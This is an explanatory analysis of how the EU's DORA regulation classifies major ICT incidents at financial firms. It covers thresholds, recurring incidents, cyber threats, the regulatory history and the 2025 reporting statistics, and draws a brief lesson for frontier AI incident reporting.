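| Reputation | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Duration or downtime | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Geographical spread | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Harm to data | No | No | No | No | No |
| Economic impact | No | No | No | No | Yes |
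| Thresholds met (n) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Malicious access (M) | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Major?** | **No** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Some of these verdicts rest on a judgement that could have gone the other way. If the bank in the first case had decided that 90 minutes without balances hindered its business objectives, the incident would have met the threshold for harm to data and been major. The broker could argue that the effect on 30 Belgian clients was too slight to count as an impact in a second Member State, which would leave only one threshold met. The €5 million delay would have been major if the bank had listed the buyer as a relevant client, because the incident would then have met the threshold for clients.

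The Belgian supervisor also may not hear about the broker's incident, even if it is classified as major. Authorities apply a separate test, in Article 11 of the classification standard, to decide whether a major incident matters to a supervisor in another Member State. The incident's root cause must come from that state, or its impact there must be "significant". Thirty clients who saw an error message for 20 minutes would probably fall short. The Belgian clients could therefore make the incident major in the Netherlands but be too few for anyone to notify the Belgian supervisor.

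### What the count leaves out

The verdict changes abruptly. In the first case, the bank's situation is almost the same after 121 minutes as after 119, but the incident is now major and the bank has to notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying it. Any rule with a cutoff has this problem, but a rule that counts thresholds has several cutoffs. A firm can have 9% of its clients locked out for an hour and 55 minutes and spend €95,000 on the repair without meeting any threshold. Slightly worse figures on any two of those three measures would make the incident major.

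The rule also gives no weight to how far an incident exceeds a threshold. A loss of €100,001 counts the same as a loss of €5 million, and locking out 10.1% of clients counts the same as locking out all of them. The clients criterion contains six alternative conditions, but an incident that meets all six still counts only once. A bank could therefore lose its whole app for 119 minutes and meet only one threshold, if it somehow avoided complaints and press coverage and kept its costs down.

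Multiplying the number of affected clients by the minutes they had to wait gives 5.4 million client-minutes for the 90-minute outage and 16,000 for the broker's fault. The outage was about 340 times larger on this measure, yet only the broker's fault counts as major. Client-minutes are a crude unit, and a supervisor may have good reason to care about a small cross-border fault, for instance if it came from a supplier that serves many brokers. But the supervisor can't tell from the count of criteria met whether this is such a case. A firm could find that out only by looking at the cause, which has no threshold.

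The gap will usually be smaller in practice than in these examples, because large incidents tend to meet several thresholds at once. A bank that locks out every client for two hours will also get complaints, appear in the news, and spend a lot of staff time. Likewise, a €5 million loss is rarely an incident's only consequence.

This also means that the thresholds are not independent pieces of evidence. If an outage lasts long enough to meet the downtime threshold, the same length makes complaints, press coverage and a €100,000 bill more likely. The firm then counts one thing, a long outage, two or three times. A simple calculation shows what this does to the rule. Assume that each of the six thresholds has a 10% chance of being met in any given incident:

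- If the six are independent of each other, an incident has an 11.4% chance of meeting at least two, or about one in nine.
- If two of the six always occur together and the other four remain independent, the chance rises to 14.7%, or about one in seven.

The increase comes from incidents that meet only the two linked thresholds. For that pair, requiring a second threshold no longer excludes any incidents, so the firm is in effect applying a single cutoff.

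The criteria can also overlap by definition. If corrupted data stops a firm from filing a mandatory report on time, the incident counts under both reputation and harm to data. If the fault also affected a licensed service, that one late report makes the incident major, even if no client notices.

Double counting can help. In the first hours of an outage, a firm may know how many people are complaining but not what the outage will cost, and overlapping thresholds make it more likely that the data it does have will reveal a serious incident. A rule with six unrelated measures would depend more on the firm getting each of them right. The drawback is that meeting two of the six criteria sounds like corroboration from two sources, when often both criteria reflect the same fact.

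The verdict can also change while the incident is going on. Further harm can only increase the number of thresholds met, but better information can reduce it. Suppose the bank in the 130-minute outage estimated from earlier Mondays that 15% of users were affected, but its login records later show that the figure was 8%. The incident now meets only the downtime threshold, and the bank can withdraw the classification. The ESAs' draft reporting template, *Data glossary and instructions for the reporting of major incidents*, includes a separate report type for this, "major incident reclassified as non-major", alongside the initial, intermediate and final reports.

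### Small incidents that add up

A firm could have the same 90-minute outage every few weeks and never have a major incident under Article 8(1). Article 8(2) covers this. A firm must treat several smaller incidents as one major incident if they meet three conditions:

- They have occurred at least twice within six months.
- They have the same apparent root cause.
- Together they meet the test for a major incident.

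Firms must check for such series once a month. The word "apparent" means they can group incidents before an investigation is finished, but it also leaves them some freedom in how broadly they describe a cause. A bank that describes the cause of its outages as "software updates" will group many incidents that have little to do with each other, while one that names the specific line of code that failed each time may never group any.

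Microenterprises, which under DORA are roughly firms with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in annual turnover or assets, are exempt. So are firms that DORA places under a simplified risk management regime, such as certain small investment firms and payment institutions. Exempt firms must still report any single incident that is major.

Article 8(2) does not explain how to add incidents together, and the result can depend on the method. Take a payment firm whose app has 200,000 clients, all in one country. The same memory fault in its login server causes three outages:

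| Date | Clients unable to log in | Downtime | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 14,000 (7%) | 50 minutes | €40,000 |
| 22 April | 12,000 (6%) | 45 minutes | €35,000 |
| 5 June | 10,000 (5%) | 40 minutes | €30,000 |
| Sum | 36,000 (18%) | 135 minutes | €105,000 |

None of the three outages meets any threshold on its own. Together they meet three (clients, downtime and economic impact), so the series is major. But the 18% figure for clients is correct only if each outage affected different people. If the 12,000 clients locked out in April and the 10,000 in June were all among the 14,000 locked out in March, the series would have affected only 7% of clients. It would then meet two thresholds and still be major.

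A firm that wanted to avoid a report could argue that downtime should not be added up either, because Article 3 measures it from when a service becomes unavailable to when it is restored. The relevant figure would then be the longest single outage, 50 minutes. If the same clients were affected each time, the series would meet only the economic impact threshold and would not be major.

If the three outages count as one incident, a strict supervisor could instead argue that it lasted from 10 March to 5 June, because the firm did not fix the memory fault until June. That is far longer than the 24-hour threshold. Under this reading, almost every recurring fault would automatically meet the duration threshold and would need to meet only one more.

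The text best supports adding up the minutes and costs across a series of recurring incidents and counting each client once, because firms have to treat the series "as one major incident". A single incident can include several interruptions, but a client affected by all of them is still one client. This is an interpretation that the published rules do not confirm. Springlex's *Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025), which reproduces one article from the EU regulation on reporting forms, shows that firms must report such a series "in an aggregated form", but the article gives no method for the aggregation.

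The EU's implementing rules for cloud providers and other digital companies under NIS2, its general cybersecurity directive, take a simpler approach. The article reproduced in Springlex's *Recurring incidents* (2024) contains the same six-month window and the same requirement of a shared apparent root cause, but the incidents together only have to meet the criterion for financial loss. Losses in euros are easy to add, and nobody has to decide whether a client who was locked out twice counts as one client or two. However, a cloud company with frequent short outages that cost it little would never have a reportable series, even if its customers suffered each time. Under DORA, the payment firm's outages can count because of how many clients they affect and how long they last, but it is uncertain how to add these up.

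It is also unclear whether the sum can include an incident outside the six-month window. If the third outage had come on 5 October instead of 5 June, it would have been more than six months after the March outage. April and October alone add up to €65,000, 85 minutes and at most 11% of clients, which meets only one threshold. But the article requires just that the incidents occurred at least twice within six months. March and April satisfy that on their own, and the article does not clearly exclude a later incident with the same cause from the sum.

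Timing also affects when the supervisor learns about a series. After the April outage, the payment firm's totals are €75,000, 95 minutes and at most 13% of clients, so it has met one threshold at most. The series qualifies as major on 5 June, but the firm may not notice until its next monthly check. By then it will have known about the outages for more than 24 hours, so it must notify the supervisor within four hours of classifying the series as major. The supervisor may therefore get the first notification nearly four months after the first outage.

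### Harm that has not happened yet

Apart from the stand-alone trigger, the test for major incidents depends on harm that has occurred or that the firm expects from something that has occurred. DORA has a separate category, the *significant cyber threat*, for threats that have not turned into incidents but whose technical characteristics indicate that they could lead to a major one. Reporting these threats is voluntary, and the European Commission regulation that sets the deadlines for incident reports also specifies what a threat notification should contain.

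Article 10 of the classification standard sets out when a threat is significant. It must meet all of these conditions:

- It could affect the firm's critical or important functions, or could affect other financial firms, suppliers, clients or counterparts.
- It has a high probability of materialising, either at the firm or at another financial firm.
- If it did materialise, it could affect critical services, meet the threshold for clients and transactions, or meet the threshold for geographical spread.

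To judge the probability, firms must consider at least the weaknesses in their systems that an attacker could exploit, what they know about the attackers' abilities and intentions, and how persistent the threat has been, including incidents at other firms. For some types of threat, a firm may also consider the remaining thresholds.

Suppose criminals are exploiting a flaw in a file-transfer program that several banks use to send payment orders. They have broken into two banks, and the manufacturer has not yet published a fix. A third bank uses the same program for its payment service and has seen no sign of an intrusion. The threat to this bank is significant because the attacks elsewhere make an attack on it likely, and a successful one would affect a critical service. The bank may tell its supervisor about the threat. If the criminals then get in and can read the payment orders, the stand-alone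 trigger applies, and the bank must report the incident.

Suppose a researcher shows that someone with an hour alone in a bank's server room could read its encryption keys. Such an attack would be very damaging, but it is unlikely at a bank that guards its server room, so the threat does not count as significant.

The conditions for classifying a threat as significant are looser than the recitals suggest. The recitals say a threat's significance depends on how likely it is to meet "the classification criteria for major incidents and their threshold". Under Article 10, a threat that could affect critical services can be significant even if the firm does not expect it to meet any threshold. For a threat to a firm's own critical functions, the last condition adds almost nothing to the first, because such a threat could by definition affect critical services. Its significance then depends mainly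 on its probability, and the Commission did not say how high a "high probability" is.

The looser test matters less than it would for incidents because nothing compulsory follows from it. In the invented cases, the broker must send its supervisor three reports about a 20-minute error message, while the bank with the unpatched payment program can say nothing. The bank has a reason to stay silent, since notifying its supervisor would reveal a weakness it has not yet fixed. But a warning could help other banks that use the program, and the third bank would have wanted one from the two that the criminals attacked first.

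## Why the regulators rejected a single trigger

The rule that DORA replaced for banks and payment firms would have made the hypothetical €80 million payment delay reportable because of its size alone. European regulators had several years of experience with that rule when they designed DORA's, and complaints about it explain some features of the new one.

### The payment rule that came first

The EBA's *Guidelines on major incident reporting under the PSD2* (2017), issued under the revised Payment Services Directive (PSD2), applied to payment service providers from 13 January 2018. The guidelines set a "lower impact level" and a "higher impact level" for their criteria. A firm had to report an incident that met one criterion at the higher level or three at the lower level.

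For example, a bank met three criteria at the lower level if its payment service was down for three hours, it alerted its top managers, and the press reported the incident. If a fault affected payments worth more than €5 million, the bank met a criterion at the higher level and needed no others. The higher level took account of how severe an incident was on a single criterion, which DORA's count of thresholds does not do.

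The higher level was too easy for large banks to reach. If a bank handles €2 billion of payments evenly over an eight-hour day, a complete system failure would hold up €5 million of payments in 72 seconds.

IR Global's *Improving major incident reporting for payment services*, an article from a network of advisory firms, summarises the EBA's findings from the early reports. About 95% concerned operational faults, and the rest security. The transactions criterion most often made an incident reportable, mainly at the higher level. Some major security incidents had not been reportable. On average, 38% of the EU's banks had submitted a report, compared with 6% of payment and e-money institutions. IR Global doubts that all the others had avoided major incidents. The thresholds may have been too high for small firms, or small firms may not have been reporting, but the percentages don't show which.

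So the payment rule led to both overreporting and underreporting. In its 2020 consultation, the EBA said it wanted to remove operational incidents that had no significant impact on firms and to capture more security incidents. According to Holland FinTech's *EBA consults on changes to its guidelines on major incident reporting* (2020), the EBA proposed raising the higher-level threshold for transactions from €5 million to €15 million, and the lower-level one to €500,000. At the lower level, an operational fault that stopped a firm from processing payments would count towards the transactions criterion only if it lasted at least an hour.

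Higher amounts and a minimum duration reduce the number of trivial reports but do not capture the missed break-ins. An intruder who looks around quietly affects no transactions, so the firm would not report the intrusion whether the threshold was €5 million, €15 million or €1. The EBA therefore also proposed a new criterion. It published the final revision in June 2021 and estimated that firms would have less reporting to do (EBA, 2021). The CSSF (2021), Luxembourg's financial supervisor, told payment firms that it now wanted reports of security incidents that "experience has shown are material".

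The EBA repealed the guidelines on 17 January 2025, when DORA began to apply, according to its *Guidelines on major incidents reporting under PSD2* page.

### All of the criteria, any of them, or some

DORA gave the ESAs a list of factors but did not specify how to combine them. The ESAs first proposed a method in a June 2023 consultation paper, *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards*. They wanted a rule that was simple enough for every type of financial firm to apply while handling an incident, covered every major incident supervisors cared about, and stayed close to the existing payment rule and NIS2.

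The ESAs' final report, published in January 2024, compares requiring firms to report an incident when it meets all the criteria, any one of them, or some combination. They expected underreporting if they required all the criteria and overreporting if any one was enough. They also considered a stricter single trigger, but concluded that it would lose information.

A simple calculation shows how far apart these options are. Assume again that an incident affects critical services and that each of the six other thresholds has a 10% chance of being met, independently of the rest:

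| Firms must report incidents that meet | Share of incidents reported |
|---|---|
| At least one threshold | 46.9% |
| At least two | 11.4% |
| At least three | 1.6% |
| All six | 0.0001% |

In practice the thresholds are correlated, so more incidents meet all six, and fewer meet at least one, than if the thresholds were independent. A rule requiring all six would still catch the fewest incidents, and a rule requiring any one would catch the most. Requiring all six would produce almost no reports. It would also exclude serious incidents for irrelevant reasons. For example, the total failure of a bank operating only in Poland could never count as major, because it would have no effect in a second Member State.

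A stricter single trigger is a more serious alternative. In this calculation, a regulator who wants firms to report 11.4% of incidents can either require two of the six thresholds, each met 10% of the time, or accept any one threshold but raise all six until each is met only 2% of the time. Both rules produce the same number of reports, but they select different incidents. Under the stricter single trigger, the supervisor would hear about the bank whose delayed payment cost it €5 million, but probably not about the outage that locked out 15% of a bank's app users for 130 minutes, because neither figure is extreme. The firm would know that the outage was moderately bad in two ways, but the rule would not use that information, which the ESAs seem to have wanted to keep.

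The ESAs chose to require a combination of criteria, which misses the €5 million delay instead. They judged that reports of incidents that are fairly bad on two dimensions are generally more useful to supervisors than reports of incidents that are very bad on only one. That seems reasonable for outages, which usually cause several kinds of harm at once, but less convincing for rare incidents that cause only one kind.

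The decision about combining criteria also affected where the ESAs could set the thresholds. For the share of clients affected, they considered figures from 5% to 25%, depending partly on whether one criterion would be enough to make an incident major. They settled on 10% because the client criterion would not trigger a report by itself. The Commission's 10% threshold therefore doesn't mark the point at which regulators consider an outage major.

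The ESAs faced the same trade-off with reputation. DORA's Article 18 mentions it together with clients and transactions, so they could have combined them in one criterion. They feared that requiring an incident to affect both reputation and, say, the number of clients would miss many incidents that supervisors would want to know about. They expected that treating reputational damage as an alternative to the number of clients, with the same weight, would lead to many reports of insignificant incidents. They made reputation a separate criterion, which also counted for less in the June 2023 draft.

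The ESAs also justified combining criteria on the grounds that the criteria depend on each other and firms should assess them together. The same dependence leads firms to count one long outage two or three times.

### Which criteria should count for more

The June 2023 draft had two classes of criteria. Clients (together with counterparts and transactions), data losses and critical services were "primary". Reputation, duration, geographical spread and economic impact were "secondary", because the ESAs considered them complementary to the primary criteria or dependent on them. An incident would have been major if it met either of these conditions:

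- It met the thresholds for two primary criteria.
- It met the thresholds for one primary criterion and at least two secondary ones.

In the draft, critical services were one of seven criteria, and an incident could be major without affecting a critical service. The seven thresholds can be met or missed in 2⁷ = 128 combinations. The draft classified 97 of these as major, while the adopted rule classifies 57 as major, leaving aside the stand-alone trigger.

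Nearly all of this difference comes from incidents that do not affect critical services. Of the 64 patterns that meet the threshold for critical services, the draft classified 59 as major and the adopted rule classifies 57. The two patterns that changed meet only one other threshold, either clients or data losses.

Those two patterns matter because most firms in DORA's scope provide licensed services, so an incident that clients notice will usually affect something critical. Under the draft, such an incident would have needed to meet only one more primary criterion to count as major, and locking out 10% of the firm's clients would have been enough. The ESAs had justified the 10% figure by saying that the number of clients affected would not trigger a report on its own, but for many outages it nearly would have.

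The invented incidents from the previous section show what the change did. The verdicts in the draft column assume that each incident met the draft's threshold for critical services:

| Incident | June 2023 draft | Adopted rule |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of app users locked out for 90 minutes | Major | Not major |
| 20-minute error at a broker, in the press and in two countries | Major | Major |
| Eleven-minute intrusion, no confirmed data loss | Not major | Major |
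| 40-minute delay to €80 million of payments | Major | Not major |

Three of the four verdicts changed. The outage and the payment delay each met two primary criteria, the payment delay because it exceeded the draft's €15 million threshold for transactions. The intrusion met only the criterion for critical services. The June 2023 draft had no stand-alone trigger for malicious access, so it would have repeated the weakness the EBA had found in the payment rule. The ESAs said their two primary criteria were useful for capturing incidents that affect critical services and cause data losses, but a firm that has just found an intruder often does not know whether it has lost any data.

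In the final report, the ESAs compared four ways to weight the criteria and chose the one in the adopted rule, under which an incident is major only if it affects critical services and the other six criteria carry equal weight. Respondents to the consultation had found the division into primary and secondary criteria too complex. This way, a firm can stop once it establishes that the incident affected no critical services, and otherwise only has to check whether the incident meets two of the other criteria.

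The ESAs had a reason for ranking the criteria, since press coverage and an effect in a second country are often less informative about an incident than the number of people it affected. When they dropped the ranking, the least informative pair of thresholds became as powerful as any other. But the broker's fault would have been major under the draft too, so the ranking as designed didn't solve this problem. To solve it, the ESAs would have had to require at least one of the more informative criteria in addition to critical services.

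### Trying candidate rules on past incidents

In the consultation paper, the ESAs said that supervisors would test the proposed approach and thresholds on data from real incident reports, and that the thresholds might change as a result. The ESAs were particularly concerned about market infrastructures such as clearing houses, which may have to meet stricter availability requirements than other firms.

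The final report analyses how candidate rules would have classified past incidents. It distinguishes prominent incidents, which a good rule should make reportable, from less prominent ones, which a good rule should mostly leave out. One candidate would have required firms to report every prominent payment incident, but also 80% of the less prominent ones. Another would have captured all the prominent payment incidents and none of the less prominent ones, but it would have missed prominent incidents in the investment sector.

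The rule worked perfectly on the payment data. It probably failed elsewhere because harm looks different in other parts of finance. A payment outage quickly affects many people and transactions, and the regulators had years of experience in measuring those. An investment firm may have a few dozen clients with a great deal of money each, and a fault that ruins a day's trading may be over in an hour. Thresholds that suit payment firms can easily miss serious incidents at investment firms.

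The perfect separation also deserves some caution, because a regulator who tries several rules on the same past incidents and keeps the best one will tend to overestimate how well it will work on new incidents. The usual remedy is to test the chosen rule on incidents that weren't used to choose it.

The main limit of the analysis is that the authorities had no data on minor incidents. Firms had reported only incidents that an earlier rule classified as major, so even the "less prominent" ones were major under that rule. The 80% figure is therefore a share of those reported incidents, and it excludes the much larger number that firms recorded only in their own logs.

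Testing a new rule only on incidents reported under the old rule can't show how many reports the new rule will produce, because the test leaves out incidents that weren't reportable before. Suppose a group of banks records 1,000 incidents a year and reports 20 of them under the old rule. The regulators test a new rule on those 20 and find that 15 would still be reportable, so they expect the number of reports to fall by a quarter. But if the new rule also makes 5% of the other 980 incidents reportable, it will add 49 reports, for a total of 64, more than three times as many as before.

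The missing data also limit the search for underreporting. Some major security incidents were not reportable under the payment rule, so reports made under it include few incidents of the type regulators most wanted to add. The argument for the stand-alone trigger for malicious access must therefore rest mostly on supervisors' experience and on reasoning about what an intruder could do.

DORA may eventually fill this gap, because firms must now record every ICT-related incident, not only the major ones. If supervisors collected a sample of those records, they could apply alternative thresholds to the unreported incidents and see how many mattered.

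### What changed after the consultation

The consultation drew 105 responses. The main figures moved as follows, and nearly all the changes make it harder for an incident to meet a threshold:

| | June 2023 draft | Adopted standard |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 10%, or 50,000 | 10%, or 100,000 |
| Financial counterparts | 10% | 30% |
| Transactions | 10%, or €15 million | 10% by number or by value |
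| Escalation to the firm's management | Counted | Dropped |

The ESAs had taken the 50,000-client threshold from the payment rule, where it applied to the higher impact level. After objections they doubled it to 100,000, so at a bank with five million app users it rose from 1% to 2% of users.

The increase from 10% to 30% of counterparts matters most for firms that deal with only a few other firms. At 10%, a firm with nine counterparts would have met the threshold whenever an incident affected one of them. At 30%, the incident must affect three. The ESAs had originally chosen 10% by analogy with the threshold for clients.

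The €15 million threshold for transactions repeated the problem that the EBA had tried to fix in 2020. The bank that handles €2 billion in an eight-hour day would have reached it in under four minutes, compared with 48 minutes for 10% of the daily value. Firms that trade securities in large blocks could have reached it with a single delayed order. The ESAs dropped the euro amount and kept only the percentages, although they kept the absolute threshold for clients and raised it. The difference makes some sense, since 100,000 people is a lot at any bank, whereas €15 million is a large sum at some firms and a routine payment at others.

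Escalation to management also came from the payment rule, where it was one of the criteria that most often led to a report. It is easy to check, since it depends only on whether someone called the board. But it measures how a firm is run more than how serious an incident is. A cautious bank that tells its managers about every fault would look worse than one that tells them about none. The criterion could also discourage staff from telling their managers about a problem, if that brought the firm closer to a report. The ESAs removed it after respondents objected.

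Some objections failed. Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft (2023), which represents the German banking associations, argued that banks can count affected transactions much more accurately than affected customers, and that the two numbers often rise and fall together and so are not independent criteria. It wanted transactions to be the only primary measure, with customers as supporting evidence, and asked the ESAs to keep the payment rule's 25% threshold.

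The point about accuracy is good, and the ESAs responded by letting firms estimate. The point about independence is weaker, because clients and transactions belong to the same criterion and together can count only once. Relying on transactions alone would also have left out firms that have none, and the ESAs had noted in the consultation paper that the term "transaction" may not apply to every service in DORA's scope. The payment rule used 25% as a threshold that was sufficient on its own, and a figure that must be combined with a second criterion can reasonably be lower.

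### One set of thresholds for 20 types of firm

DORA required the ESAs to keep the standard proportionate, and in particular to consider whether small firms have enough staff to manage an incident quickly. The ESAs rejected separate thresholds for each sector or type of firm in favour of a uniform set, because DORA was meant to harmonise reporting and they worried that very detailed rules would accidentally leave some firms out. They tried to make the uniform thresholds proportionate by combining percentages, which scale with a firm's size, with absolute figures aimed at large firms.

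The BVI (2023), the association of German fund managers, disagreed, saying that the draft did not take enough account of proportionality, particularly for asset managers and for investment firms with services such as portfolio management. A firm with few clients can easily meet a percentage threshold. If a manager has eight institutional clients and a fault delays a monthly statement for one of them, the fault has affected 12.5% of its clients and met the threshold. At a bank, a fault would have to affect tens of thousands of people to reach the same percentage.

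Requiring two criteria helps small firms here, because the manager's incident would still have to meet a second threshold. A late statement to one client probably costs little and does not reach the press. But if the client is in another Member State, the incident may already meet the second threshold.

For market infrastructures, the ESAs had the opposite concern, that uniform thresholds might be too lenient and might even conflict with stricter duties elsewhere in EU law, such as the deadlines some of them face for restoring their systems. A two-hour outage can be more serious at a clearing house than at a crowdfunding platform. Uniform thresholds let supervisors compare reports across sectors, but the same figure will be too strict for some firms and too lax for others.

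### A single harm cutoff is a different rule

The single trigger that the ESAs rejected covered clients, duration, data and the other criteria, but meeting any one of them would have been enough. A single harm cutoff covers only one kind of harm. None of the ESAs' three options worked that way, so their arguments apply to such a cutoff only in part.

The objection about overreporting mostly does not apply to a single harm cutoff. A rule that accepts any one of seven criteria leads to many reports because incidents can qualify in seven ways, but a regulator can set a single cutoff high enough that reports are rare. If the regulator cares about only one kind of harm and firms can measure it quickly, such a cutoff is simpler than anything the ESAs considered, and the respondents who complained about complexity might have preferred it.

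The objection about lost information applies more strongly to a single harm cutoff than to a stricter rule with many alternative criteria. Under the stricter rule, firms still have to look at every type of harm before they decide that none is extreme, whereas a single cutoff lets them ignore all but one. Moving the cutoff can't fix this, as the EBA's experience with break-ins shows.

A regulator can also combine the two designs. Under the payment rule, one very large figure was enough to make an incident reportable, and otherwise three smaller ones were needed. But €5 million was not a very large figure for a big bank. The ESAs' reasons for preferring a combination of criteria do not rule out an additional single trigger at a much higher level, such as a direct loss of several million euros to clients. DORA has one stand-alone trigger for malicious access and could have had another for extreme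 harm, which would have made the €5 million payment delay reportable.

For frontier AI, the ESAs' procedure is more relevant than their figures, which are of little use. Even with reports collected under an earlier rule, the ESAs ended up with a candidate that worked perfectly for payments but missed prominent incidents at investment firms, which resemble payment firms much more than AI developers do. A regulator that borrowed DORA's thresholds for AI incidents would be extrapolating further from less data. It could require developers to log all their incidents, including minor ones, and test candidate rules on those logs before fixing any numbers.

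## What the rule caught in its first year

Financial firms in the EU reported 3,383 major ICT-related incidents for 2025, according to the report the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) published on 3 June 2026. Most did little measurable harm. The ESAs think this is mainly because firms responded well, while large banks say the rule makes them report incidents that don't matter.

### How the ESAs counted

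The ESAs counted incidents that occurred in 2025 and for which the firm had sent its final report by 5 February 2026. They wanted to exclude open incidents, which a firm might still reclassify as non-major. The cutoff is just late enough to include an incident on New Year's Eve, for which the firm would notify its supervisor by 1 January, send the intermediate report by 4 January and send the final report by 4 February.

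The ESAs left out about 15% of the major incidents that firms notified in 2025 because those incidents had no final report by the cutoff, so the total was probably close to 4,000. The missing incidents are unlikely to be a random sample. Some firms were probably just late, but others may have had complicated incidents that needed several intermediate updates, each of which restarts the one-month deadline. The published figures may therefore understate harm a little. The effect can't be very large, though, because almost 60% of the counted incidents affected fewer than 1,000 clients. Even if every missing incident had affected at least 1,000, those smaller incidents would still make up about 51% of the total.

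About 93% of submissions passed the ESAs' basic checks and entered the database. The ESAs did not yet have a full set of automated checks, so they cleaned up formats and country codes and translated some entries into English. They could not fix every problem in the fields for clients, counterparts, transactions and money recovered, and based those figures on less information than the rest. These fields matter most for judging how serious the incidents were.

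### Who reported, and on which criteria

The 3,383 major incidents come to 0.18 per firm, which implies that roughly 18,800 firms were subject to DORA. At least 82% of those firms do not appear in the data, since 3,383 incidents can involve at most 3,383 firms.

Banks accounted for more than 60% of the incidents, with an average of 0.57 per bank, and payment firms for another 16%, with 0.23 per firm. These figures give an estimate of about 0.06 per firm for all the other sectors combined, roughly a tenth of the rate for banks. The ESAs offer three explanations: banks and payment firms have had to report major incidents since 2018, many small banks share the same systems, and many people use banking and payment services every day and quickly notice when they fail. They warn that the number of incidents is not a measure of risk. The law firm Pillsbury tells its clients that a high count may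 reflect how well a firm detects and reports incidents more than how fragile its systems are.

If that is right, a low count may reflect poor detection or reporting. An insurer that did not have to report incidents before 2025 may have had few major ones, or may not have recognised them. The ESAs can't tell which from the reports they received.

Firms classified incidents as major mostly under two criteria, one covering duration and downtime and the other covering clients, counterparts and transactions. About 16% of major incidents met the threshold for reputational impact. AFME's *DORA Incident Reporting* (2026), the bank lobby group's response to the ESAs, identifies geographical spread as the third most common criterion. An incident can meet several criteria, so the shares for different criteria overlap.

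Given the thresholds, one would expect downtime and clients to feature prominently. Both are easy to measure early, and a long outage of a popular service will often meet both thresholds. Neither is very high for a service with few users.

About a third of the incidents (1,056) affected more than one country. Around a third of those affected one or two Member States, and about 8% of all major incidents affected more than ten countries, mostly because of system or process failures.

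System failures made up 51% of major incidents by type, external events 27% and payment-related incidents 18%. The ESAs suspect that firms underreported the payment-related type, because they could select several types but may have selected only one. Third parties, such as IT suppliers, infrastructure operators and other financial firms, caused 29% of all major incidents.

Only 10% of major incidents, or roughly 340, were related to cybersecurity. The stand-alone trigger for malicious access was the regulators' main measure for catching the break-ins that the old payment rule missed, but if firms labelled break-ins correctly, it can account for at most about one report in ten. The actual share is probably lower, because a third of the attacks were distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic to make it unavailable. Such an attack doesn't require access to the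 firm's systems, so the firm has to report it only if it meets two of the ordinary thresholds. Another 31% of the attacks involved the theft or manipulation of data.

The ESAs suggest that the low number of cybersecurity incidents shows that firms' safeguards work. The low number could also mean that firms missed some intrusions. The ESAs say that banks may report more attacks partly because they monitor their systems better, which implies that firms in other sectors may be missing some.

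The 2025 figure may also be a poor guide to later years. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the European Systemic Risk Board warned on 7 July 2026 that frontier AI models can find weaknesses and carry out attacks too quickly for firms to respond. The Board had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" within a few months.

### One event, many reports

The 3,383 incidents come from a smaller number of separate events because every affected firm files its own report. The ESAs call this a multiplier effect and say a single failure can lead to dozens of related major incidents. They don't estimate how many separate events there were, but the number of reports rose visibly in February, April and May 2025.

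The February spike came from TARGET, the system through which the euro area's central banks settle payments and securities trades between banks. On 27 February, a storage component failed in a way that nobody had seen before in similar systems. The large-payment service was down for about ten hours and the securities service for about eight, while instant payments were partly disrupted for about one hour. The central banks switched to a backup site and checked their data before restarting. Some people received their salaries and pensions late.

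A bank that relied on TARGET for a critical service could have met the two-hour downtime threshold through no fault of its own. It would then have needed to meet only one more threshold, such as the one for transactions, for the incident to count as major. It also had to explain the root cause of a failure in someone else's storage system. AFME's *DORA Incident Reporting* (2025), a paper on its members' first six months under DORA, uses the TARGET outage as an example of banks being asked a question they couldn't answer without help.

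The April spike came from the power cut that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April and lasted about ten hours. The large banks and insurers kept their data centres running on backup generators, and their apps and websites kept working. But many customers had no internet connection, branches had no power, and payment terminals in shops lost their connection or ran out of battery. It is debatable whether all of this counts as an ICT-related incident under DORA, which requires that the security of the network and information systems was compromised. A branch without power fits that definition more easily than a working app that customers can't reach.

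Supervisors did not need hundreds of reports to learn about the blackout in Spain. They could still use the reports to see which banks coped better than others, but that is a different purpose from early warning.

The multiplier effect can also make one large incident look like many small ones. Suppose a supplier runs online banking for 45 small savings banks in one country, each with 6,000 online customers. Its system fails for three hours and locks out 900 customers (15%) at each bank. Every bank meets the thresholds for clients and downtime, so each files a report listing fewer than 1,000 affected clients. If a single bank with 270,000 online customers had the same failure, the harm would be the same, but the bank would file one report listing 40,500 affected clients.

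### How much harm the incidents did

The ESAs' figures on impact are strikingly low for incidents that are by definition supposed to have a "high adverse impact":

| Impact | Share of major incidents |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 clients affected, or none | Almost 60% |
| No transactions affected | 32% |
| Some transactions affected, but fewer than 1,000 | 26% |
| More than a million transactions affected | 1% (30 incidents) |
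| Other financial firms (counterparts) affected | Less than 18% |
| No costs reported | Almost 40% |
| Costs below €1,000 | About 10% |
| Cost field left blank | 15% |

The ESAs say that two thirds of the incidents affected no transactions or fewer than 1,000, but their figures for those two groups, 32% and 26%, add up to 58%.

The cost figures are the least reliable. Staff time counts towards the cost, and even a short outage usually takes several people a few hours to handle, so a cost of zero is hard to believe for most major incidents. The ESAs say the zeros may be errors. Some firms also entered dates instead of amounts in the field for money recovered from insurers and others.

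Even so, at least half of the major incidents probably qualified without meeting the threshold for economic impact, either through two of the other five thresholds or through the stand-alone trigger. About half of the incidents had reported costs below €1,000, less than a hundredth of the €100,000 threshold, and adding forgotten staff time would rarely close that gap.

An incident that affects fewer than 1,000 clients can meet the 10% threshold only if fewer than 10,000 clients use the service. Some firms have services that small, especially firms that serve other businesses. The other incidents that affected fewer than 1,000 clients must have qualified through transactions, counterparts, a client that the firm considers especially relevant, or criteria that don't depend on clients. For example, if a bank's internal system serves branches in two countries and fails for three hours on a Saturday,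 the failure meets the thresholds for downtime and geographical spread, even if no customer notices.

### Good containment or a low bar?

The ESAs think firms often detected incidents in time and contained them before they could spread. As evidence, they note that most firms first restored the service with a quick technical fix and then improved their monitoring, testing and procedures. But they write only that the low impact is "possibly suggesting" effective containment. Ropes & Gray told its clients, without that qualification, that quick detection and response had generally limited the harm.

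Containment surely explains some of the low impact, but the ESAs' data can't show how much, because incidents contained early enough never count as major and so are not included. The best evidence of good containment would be in firms' internal logs of minor incidents, which the ESAs did not have.

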